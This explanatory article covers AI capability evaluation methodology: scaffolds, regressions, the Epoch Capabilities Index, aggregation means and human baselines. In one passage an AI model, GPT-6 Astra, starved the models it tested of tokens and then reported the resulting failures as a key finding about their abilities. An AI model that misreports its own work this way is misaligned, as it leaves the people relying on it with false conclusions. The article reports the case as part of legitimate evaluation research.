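# Designing evaluations of general AI capability that report regressions and failure distributions

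## What a capability evaluation consists of

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Evaluators run the system on a set of tasks under stated conditions, grade its output and report the results. Developers publish these results when they release a new system, buyers use them to choose between products, and officials cite them in policy debates. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that takes in and generates text and that people can use for many purposes. Evaluators therefore usually aim to measure general capability, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks.

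A capability evaluation uses an evaluation suite, which is a set of tasks with rules for running a system on them, grading its output and reporting the results. A suite that many groups share is usually called a benchmark, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. Readers of a leaderboard mostly see one number per system, but the evaluator has a record for every task. Only these records contain much of what a buyer or an engineer would want to know, such as which tasks the system fails and which of those it used to pass.

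### From a single task to a score

A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success, such as a bug to fix or a flight to book. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) calls solving mazes the task and each maze an "instance" of it. People who test AI agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps, mostly use "task" for the single problem.

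A grader turns an attempt into a verdict. It can be code, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the grader should check for the reservation in the airline's database. Code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a good answer its author did not foresee. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a task as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better deal. Model graders handle free-form answers better but are less consistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it graded again, even with its randomness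 setting at zero.

A language model on its own cannot book anything. It needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, who use the common alternative name "harness", describe the loop in detail. The scaffold converts the state of the environment, say an error message, into text the model can use. It selects which instructions, tool descriptions and earlier steps go into the model's input. The model then proposes an action; the scaffold checks the action against its permissions, carries it out, stores the result and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. (Confusingly, an "evaluation harness" is something else: the software that hands out the tasks and collects the grades.)

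Because the loop could run for a very long time, the evaluator sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a system may read and write while attempting a task. Readers need to know this budget to interpret a score. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from an international network of government bodies, more reasoning effort generally improves performance and costs more, by amounts that vary with the subject.

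The same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. NAAIMES warns that outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests, and advises running each item several times. Burden defines a system's performance on an instance as the expected value ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)], where R(π, μ) is the result that system π gets on instance μ. For pass-or-fail tasks, ψ is the long-run success rate, and a single run gives only a very rough estimate of it because the result is either 0 or 1.

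How to summarise several runs depends on what the user needs. In Anthropic's example, an agent has a 75% chance of success per trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, known as pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, written pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts, while pass^3 suits a company whose customers get one attempt each.

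An aggregate score is one number that summarises results over many tasks or benchmarks. The simplest is the share of tasks solved, though some organisations fit a statistical model to many benchmarks and publish a composite index. Whatever the formula, the score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the system. *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the agent then passes 1,000 additional trials with the reward directly in front of it, its score rises from 50% to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before.

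The last part, a human baseline, is optional. It is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, and it helps a reader judge whether, say, 10% is a strong result or a poor one. A task is human-relative if evaluators interpret its result by comparing it with what people achieve on the same task. Human-agnostic tasks, such as producing a proof that a computer can check or a measurable speed-up of a program, have their own scale and need no human result.

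### Why the thing tested is a configured system

Leaderboards commonly list a score under a model's name, but the score also depends on other components, such as the scaffold, and changing them can move it a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. According to the same paper, the gains that researchers typically present as meaningful model advances are two to four points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, found that changing the scaffold moved scores on a related coding benchmark by up to 11 points for one model and up to 15 for another.

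Some of these gaps will be partly luck. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 0.267, or four tasks. The noise from running each task only once was 0.133, or two tasks. This small experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, though the larger benchmarks support the same conclusion.

The problem remains even when there is no scaffold. Two published scores for the LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the evaluation harness. Hardware matters too. Anthropic points out that a brief spike in memory use can make the test machine kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

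In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the language model itself by holding the rest of the setup constant. They gave every model the same style of prompt, because details of prompting alone could move one model's accuracy on one set of questions from 30% to 80%. They acknowledged that a model may do better with a prompt that suits it.

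*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings of AI agents would hold up if conditions changed. Its coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked, divided by that variance plus the noise that could reorder them. Depending on the benchmark, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models considered apart from their scaffolds. An agent leaderboard can therefore rank these pairs reliably even when, on some benchmarks, it is a very unreliable guide to how the models themselves compare.

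A correction factor for the scaffold would not help much, since a scaffold's effect depends on the model it is paired with. Zhang and colleagues crossed four scaffolds with several models and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed from model to model. Grynets and colleagues found that one configuration change raised accuracy by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in a second and had no effect in a third. Hardy and colleagues found that a different scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, so a task that was previously solved can fail even though the model is unchanged. A "version" is therefore best understood as the whole configured system at a given date.

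### An upgrade worth four points

Suppose that a suite has 1,000 tasks and that a developer runs the old and the new version of a system on all of them. The old version solves 700 and the new one 740. Set side by side, task by task, the results look like this:

| | New version solves | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Old version fails | 80 | 220 | 300 |
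| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

A leaderboard would correctly show a rise of four points, from 70% to 74%. On 1,000 tasks, the new version could have reached that score by keeping all 700 old successes and adding 40, or by losing 260 and gaining 300. From the two scores alone, we can tell only that it lost between 0 and 260 tasks, and we need the individual records to find that it lost 40.

Each of those 40 tasks is a negative flip, a task that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. They make up 5.7% of the tasks the old version solved. If a user's jobs resemble the suite, there is roughly a one in eighteen chance that the new version will fail at a particular job the user relied on the old version to do. Churn, the share of tasks whose result changed in either direction, is 120 in 1,000, or 12%, which is three times the headline change.

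A regression is something an earlier version could do that a later version does worse or no longer does. The 40 negative flips are only candidate regressions, because the new version might pass some of them on a second attempt. Distinguishing a real decline from chance requires repeated runs and a statistical test.

A failure distribution is how failures are spread over tasks, repeated runs, causes and degrees of harm. Two systems that each fail 260 tasks can have very different failure distributions if one fails nearly every task of one kind and the other's failures show no visible pattern.

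Some of the 220 tasks that neither version solves may also be broken. Anthropic has found that when leading models fail a task in every one of many trials, the task usually has a flaw such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty grader. Someone has to read these tasks before counting them as evidence of missing abilities.

### How calls for task-level results arose

Psychologists who give people batteries of tests look at the pattern of scores as well as the total. Two people may both score 75% overall, one with a memory deficit and the other with trouble planning. *Not a Number*, a 2022 conference paper, applied this approach to 68 AI agents and 99 simple tasks from a competition in which agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. It labelled each task by features such as the reward's size and distance. Two of the agents had similar success rates, but one did well whenever the reward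 was large and close, so a user could predict where it would fail, while the other's failures followed no such pattern. The paper compares them to two self-driving cars, one that struggles on winding roads in fog and one that occasionally crashes for no apparent reason.

Later that year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford released HELM, a benchmark covering 30 models and 42 scenarios. Until then, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. HELM raised the average to 96%. The group also published every raw prompt and reply so that others could redo the analysis without repeating the 4,939 runs, which had cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

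In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to break results down by features that affect performance, to design and label benchmarks so that such breakdowns are possible, and to release the result on every instance along with information about the instance. Their best-known example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but got darker-skinned women wrong 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. They also cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They acknowledge that labelling is laborious, that small subsets of data can produce spurious findings, and that researchers fear others will discover flaws in their systems or publish first.

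Some of this has since happened. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. Batzner and colleagues' repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in a common format, with an optional file for task-by-task results. In its official guidance, NAAIMES now says that summary statistics are insufficient on their own and tells evaluators to keep full logs and sort failures into categories.

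Everyday practice seems to lag well behind. The OpenEval paper says evaluators still routinely discard item-level evidence once they have the aggregate, and in the repository of Batzner and colleagues, 98% of the rows do not identify the platform that ran the model. Developers may train on published tasks, knowingly or not, and so spoil them as a test. That is a good reason to keep the text of the tasks private, but evaluators can still publish a list of task numbers marked pass or fail. Such a list reveals no questions and would be enough to find the 40 lost tasks in the example.

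### What a full report has to answer

The US standards agency, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Put in that order, the questions for the example are these:

1. What claim should the result support, and is it a claim about a model or about a configured system? How much of general capability can a move from 70% to 74% stand for?
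2. Which of the 1,000 tasks need a human baseline, who were the people behind it, and which tasks have a scale of their own?
3. What exactly ran, with which scaffold, settings and token budget, and what did the 740 successes cost?
4. Which 40 tasks did the new version lose, how many of those losses are real, and has the developer told its users?
5. How do the 260 failures fall across kinds of task and repeated runs, what caused them, and how much harm would each do in use?
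6. Would another suite give the same picture?

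## Why one overall score overstates general capability

A rise from 70% to 74% on 1,000 tasks is an improvement on those tasks. Calling it a gain in general capability assumes that the tasks represent everything else the system might have to do, and that a gain in one ability makes up for a gap in another. Overall scores mislead in four ways. High scores on some abilities offset low or zero scores on others. The suite may contain no task for an important ability. Whoever compiles the score may use the best setting for each benchmark, so no single configuration of the system achieves the overall score. Developers also train towards the benchmarks that people watch, which can raise scores more than it raises ability elsewhere.

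Adding more benchmarks seems to address at least the missing abilities. The best-documented attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to rank models across dozens of benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on it and, a few years later, strong ones all score near 100%. Models are also rarely tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A plain average of these scores would favour models that happened to be tested on easy benchmarks.

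The index borrows a solution from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more index points to get from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

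Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the score. This lets the index compare models tested on different benchmarks. If one model was tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, and another was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, their capabilities come out at about 140 and 150. The comparison relies on other models that were tested on both benchmarks, or that connect them through a chain of other benchmarks. Without this overlap, nobody could tell whether 72% on ARC-AGI is harder to reach than 39% on WeirdML.

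In practice Epoch AI estimates everything at once:

1. It rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0. Where it knows that some questions are faulty, it also rescales so that the best attainable score counts as 1. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate at 43% for the first version of the main tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.
2. For each model and benchmark, it keeps the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and provider.
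3. It drops models that have fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near either end carry little information.
4. It fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. The result for each model is an average estimate and a 90% interval.
5. It stretches and shifts the scale to give two reference models fixed values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

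The last step is needed because the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Halving every capability and difficulty and doubling every slope, for example, would not change the predicted scores.

The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The upgrade from 70% to 74% in the running example would correspond to about 2.5 index points if the suite had WeirdML's slope, and slightly less than one if it had ARC-AGI's.

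### The case for a single dimension

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would work, and in several respects it does. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. The estimates also predicted a result from outside the data, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), against a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. (Epoch AI has since made the time horizon one of the index's inputs, so it can no longer serve as an outside check.)

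Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* approaches the same question without the S-curve. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variance, whereas no weighted sum would explain much if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. The benchmarks that dominate this component range from graduate-level science questions to software engineering, and all had positive weights of similar size. Models that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on the rest. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases, which probably makes the data look somewhat more uniform than they are.

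The second component was the only remaining one that stood out from what random data would produce, and it barely did. It had high positive weights on tasks that involve computer use or office work, and negative weights on vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised it as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own fit, where Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

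This residue is small, but it affects how to interpret the main dimension. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers have the resources to work on all of them at once. Benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds, but a high index score is good evidence about an untested task only in the deep one. In the contingent world, it is evidence only about the kinds of work developers have chosen to pursue. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent view, and the heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

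The single dimension also depends on who takes the tests. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. A 2026 extension of the index therefore includes human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, and scores every person and model on four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and the question-answering that older benchmarks tested. By August 2026 the best models scored above every human group on science but below human experts on puzzles.

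These four axes are less certain than the single axis. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different axes until the modellers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The contrast between puzzles and science questions does not depend on the model, because it is visible in the raw scores.

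### How averaging lets strengths offset gaps

Suppose system A scores 0.8 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 1.0 on eight and 0 on the other two. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.8, so a leaderboard using that mean would show a tie. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0.8 for A and 0 for B, because a single zero makes the product zero.

The arithmetic mean is compensatory, meaning that a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean is much less so. Both belong to one family, the generalised mean, in which an exponent p sets how much compensation to allow:

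M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest single score as p decreases without limit. System A scores 0.8 for every p. System B scores 0.8 at p = 1, 0.64 at p = 0.5 and about 0.41 at p = 0.25.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. By that measure, A still gets 0.8, while B drops to about 0.28. The paper applies the measure to GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores under a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58% and its coherence-based score was 24%, compared with 27% and 7% for GPT-4. GPT-5 had scored zero on storing long-term memories, which greatly lowered its coherence-based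 score.

The measure shows a gap that the ordinary mean hides, but its exact value depends on choices that the data do not settle. If the exponent ranged from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, B would get about 0.56, twice as much. The value also depends on how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces them with a floor of 0.000001 to keep the formula from breaking down, and GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16% is above zero only because of this floor. For system B, the same floor gives a geometric mean of about 0.06, while a floor of 0.01 would give 0.40. A short test is not enough to choose between these floors, because nobody could tell from it whether a system's real success rate was one in a million or one in a hundred.

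Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 use unrelated scales, and another range of exponents could have produced a closer or worse match.

Choosing which abilities to list is also a judgement. If someone split one of B's two missing abilities into three, B would have four zeros among twelve abilities, and its arithmetic mean would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 even though the system had not changed.

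It may be easier to settle the matter by asking what the work requires. Suppose that each job draws on a random selection of the ten abilities, that it fails if any one of them fails, and that A's failures are independent of one another. The two systems then complete these shares of jobs:

| Abilities each job needs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 51% | 47% |
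| 5 | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 11% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is right for jobs that need one ability. B's gaps matter more when a job combines more abilities. None of these averages reflects that B's failures, unlike A's, are predictable, so a company can send elsewhere any work that needs the two abilities B lacks.

An average also hides how difficult the failed tasks were. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They recommend plotting success against difficulty and scoring generality by how tightly the successes cluster on the easy side. The plot is useful, but the score makes sense only for comparing systems with about the same average. By their formula, a system that solves only the easiest tasks has a tighter cluster than one that solves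 everything up to a high level of difficulty, and so counts as more general.

Real models also have uneven profiles, though less extreme than B's. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index that uses only software-engineering benchmarks. A software company that bought the overall leader would have bought the weaker model for its purpose. Such domain scores take little extra work and improve on a single total, but they can rest on as few as two benchmarks with scores between 5% and 95%, the minimum given in Epoch AI's FAQ, *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

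### What the benchmarks leave out and what they attract

An overall score can't reflect untested abilities, however it is calculated, and benchmark designers leave some out deliberately. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to track the fields where frontier models will matter most, and they expect many other tasks not to justify the price of the best models. That choice is reasonable for an investor who follows the frontier, but a city council would learn little about its own work from the same ranking.

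Scoring requirements also limit what an index covers. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI excludes benchmarks that rank models by which of two answers people prefer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often keep to tasks that are easy to grade. Any index therefore contains little work whose quality takes an expert an hour to judge, however many benchmarks it combines.

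Developers can train on material that resembles a well-known benchmark, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index then overestimates some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be wider than it looks. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, but the index is reasonably protected against this because Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 depend on developers' own reports and are mostly old. Independent testing does not protect against training to the test, because a model trained for a benchmark will do well on it whoever runs it.

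An overall score can also understate ability, since a highly specialised model may score low on the index while being excellent in its field. The score overstates a model's breadth more reliably than its skill at any particular task.

### The best setting for every benchmark

The ECI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings because Epoch AI wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Suppose a model's fast setting scores 80% on one benchmark and 60% on another, an average of 70%, while its slow setting scores 70% and 75%, an average of 72.5%. The rule combines 80% with 75%, for an average of 77.5%, which no user can get without knowing in advance which setting suits each task.

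Chance adds to the effect. If four settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of two points, the highest of the four scores will be about two points too high on average. A model with many settings has more chances at a high score than a model with one, which gives it a small advantage unrelated to its capability.

The rule suits someone who wants to know what a model could do when used skillfully, such as an official assessing a dangerous capability. It does not suit a buyer, who will run one configuration or at most a few. It also does not suit a comparison between an old and a new version, because a default setting can get worse while the best setting improves. In the running example, the 700 and 740 successes must each come from one fixed configuration, or readers cannot interpret the 40 lost tasks.

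### Two tied models on real work

Epoch AI has itself tested how far scores on the index reflect performance on ordinary work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list five areas in *The Epoch Brief*: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. The researchers graded the output against the standards they apply to colleagues.

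Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work had a person submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can meet many criteria, such as working code and a tidy layout, even when its conclusion is unusable.

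*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round, held in November with newer models. It again covered six models, and the researchers graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The two models in the title were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

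The 17-point gap is uncertain because the October round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so one or two lucky results could move an average by several points. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and a law firm or a hospital might find a different gap, or one in the opposite direction. Still, Epoch has no obvious reason to discredit its own index, and 17 points is a large gap for two models that dozens of benchmarks could not separate. The most likely explanation is that Epoch's work draws on abilities that the benchmarks test only lightly, such as judging which result matters.

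The two rounds are harder to compare with each other because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results. Fable 5.1 could now do that task acceptably most of the time. Removing mastered tasks is a sensible way to find out what remains to automate, but an evaluator who keeps doing so will see average scores stay flat while the models improve.

The 65% is itself an average over both criteria and tasks, so high scores on some can offset low scores on others. In this study, no task met the full standard, and that result is more useful to an employer than the average.

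### Why a ten-point gain has no fixed size

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Critics of such indices argue that AI capability has no interval scale, or at least that nobody has found one. A pupil who gets 60% on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 40%, but nobody could say by how much.

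The distances between models' ECI scores come mainly from the S-curve. Under the logistic function, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%, and a rise from 90% to 94% counts nearly three times as much as the running example's rise from 70% to 74%. Other S-shaped curves, with thinner tails or a lopsided shape, could fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve once shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the scores can still rank the models but can't determine the distances between them.

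Comparing Epoch AI's capabilities index with METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of scale can matter. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if a model scoring 140 could handle half-hour tasks, a model at 150 would handle two-hour tasks and a model at 160 eight-hour tasks. The two steps are equal on the index, but the second is four times as large as the first when measured in hours. The same progress therefore looks steady on one graph and accelerating on the other, even though both rank the models in the same order. Neither scale is a truer measure of capability, since a task that takes a person four times as long is not obviously four times as hard.

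This objection matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues propose using the index to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. A smooth change of scale can turn a gradual curve into a straight line, or the reverse, so gradual acceleration on such a graph is weak evidence that progress sped up. A sharp kink is better evidence because a smooth change of scale cannot remove it, but a kink can also come from a change in the benchmarks. From 2024 onwards, designers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to train models for these skills. Some of the apparent acceleration in that year may therefore reflect the new mix of benchmarks.

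### When an aggregate is the right tool

Despite these problems, an overall score still ranks models fairly reliably when the gaps are wide. A model at 174 is clearly more capable than one at 130, and no single benchmark could show this, because any test hard enough for the first would leave the second near zero. An index such as the ECI is the best tool available for tracking long-run trends, making rough forecasts, or choosing which five of fifty models to examine more closely. An average over many benchmarks is also less sensitive than any one of them to a faulty test or a lucky run.

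Small gaps deserve much less trust. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own data have not. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and 164 when Lee compared them, and 169 and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October bulletin. A lead of two or three points is a poor reason to prefer a model if scores can move that much between fits.

A plain percentage is useful when a company builds its 1,000 tasks by sampling its own past jobs and every failure costs about the same. A score of 74% is then the share of future jobs the company can expect the new version to complete, which is 40 more per thousand than the old version. This use doesn't depend on a theory of general capability. Gains on some tasks can offset losses on others without harm, because the company would accept that trade in its actual work.

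Few suites meet those conditions. Where the tasks come from public benchmarks, an evaluator can still publish the total alongside the score for each ability, with the lowest score shown prominently, and a list of the abilities that no task covered. Any claim based on the total then has to be limited to the tasks and configuration tested. The running example supports the claim that the new version solves 74% of these tasks in this configuration, up from 70% for the previous version. Claiming that the new version is more capable in general would require evidence that the gains extend to work outside the suite.

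## Choosing tasks that compare systems with people

A human baseline shows whether a score of 74% is strong or weak, and it helps employers and officials work out which jobs a system could take over. But these answers depend on who took the test and how, and benchmark reports often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants.

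### Building a human baseline

A human-relative task takes five steps:

1. Name the reference group before testing anyone. It should match the claim, so a claim about replacing radiologists needs radiologists.
2. Recruit a sample that represents the group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI systems can do in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them.
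3. Give people and systems the same items, instructions, answer format, tools and time, and report any differences that remain. Pay belongs in the report too, because a bonus for good answers can change how hard people try.
4. Report the spread of human scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends publishing each person's answers, so that others can work out the best and worst scores and the gap between them.
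5. Give the share of the group that the system outscores, along with the uncertainty in both the human and the system results.

An evaluator who skips the human baseline should explain why and, under the STREAM standard, provide another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or an expert forecast.

Suppose that a system scores 60 on a test where the median adult scores 50 and the median specialist 85. The system is "human-level" if the reference group is adults, but not if it is specialists. The medians alone also leave open how unusual a score of 60 is within each group. If scores follow a bell curve, the answer depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread:

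| Reference group | Median | Standard deviation | Share of the group below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, wide spread | 50 | 15 | 75% |
| Adults, narrow spread | 50 | 5 | 98% |
| Specialists | 85 | 10 | under 1% |

The sample also has to be large enough. With the wide spread, the median of ten adults has a margin of error of about 11 points, so if the sample median is 50, the true median could still be above 60. With 100 adults, the margin is about four points.

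The answer key may need checking as well. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that when people redid several common benchmarks, their judgements often disagreed with the single answer marked correct. This is a serious fault in a test of whether a system responds as people do. It matters less in arithmetic, where an answer can be correct even if most people get it wrong.

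### Test conditions can reverse the result

Kang and colleagues also measured how much test conditions affect people's scores. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and reduced each to two answers. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before or after the image. People got 67% right when they glimpsed the image without knowing the question, and 81% when they knew the question and had no time limit. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat the people who saw the question first and had no time limit.

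Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take these tests, but it can put people at a disadvantage. On V\*, a benchmark that tests small details in large images, their participants scored 61% in this condition, while the benchmark's own report gives a human accuracy of 99%. The two figures come from different question sets and answer formats, but the most likely reason for the large gap is that participants saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in. A model that receives the full-resolution image should therefore be compared with people who can enlarge it.

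The answer format also affects scores. When the team restored the original two to five options on some of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Comparing a human score from one format with a model score from the other would have produced a large gap unrelated to ability.

### Profiles across ten abilities

Two prominent proposals use human comparisons to measure progress towards AGI. Both divide cognition into ten abilities, but they use people in different ways.

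*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework with eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Evaluators would test each faculty with several private tasks in different formats, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. A large sample of adults would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The system's profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

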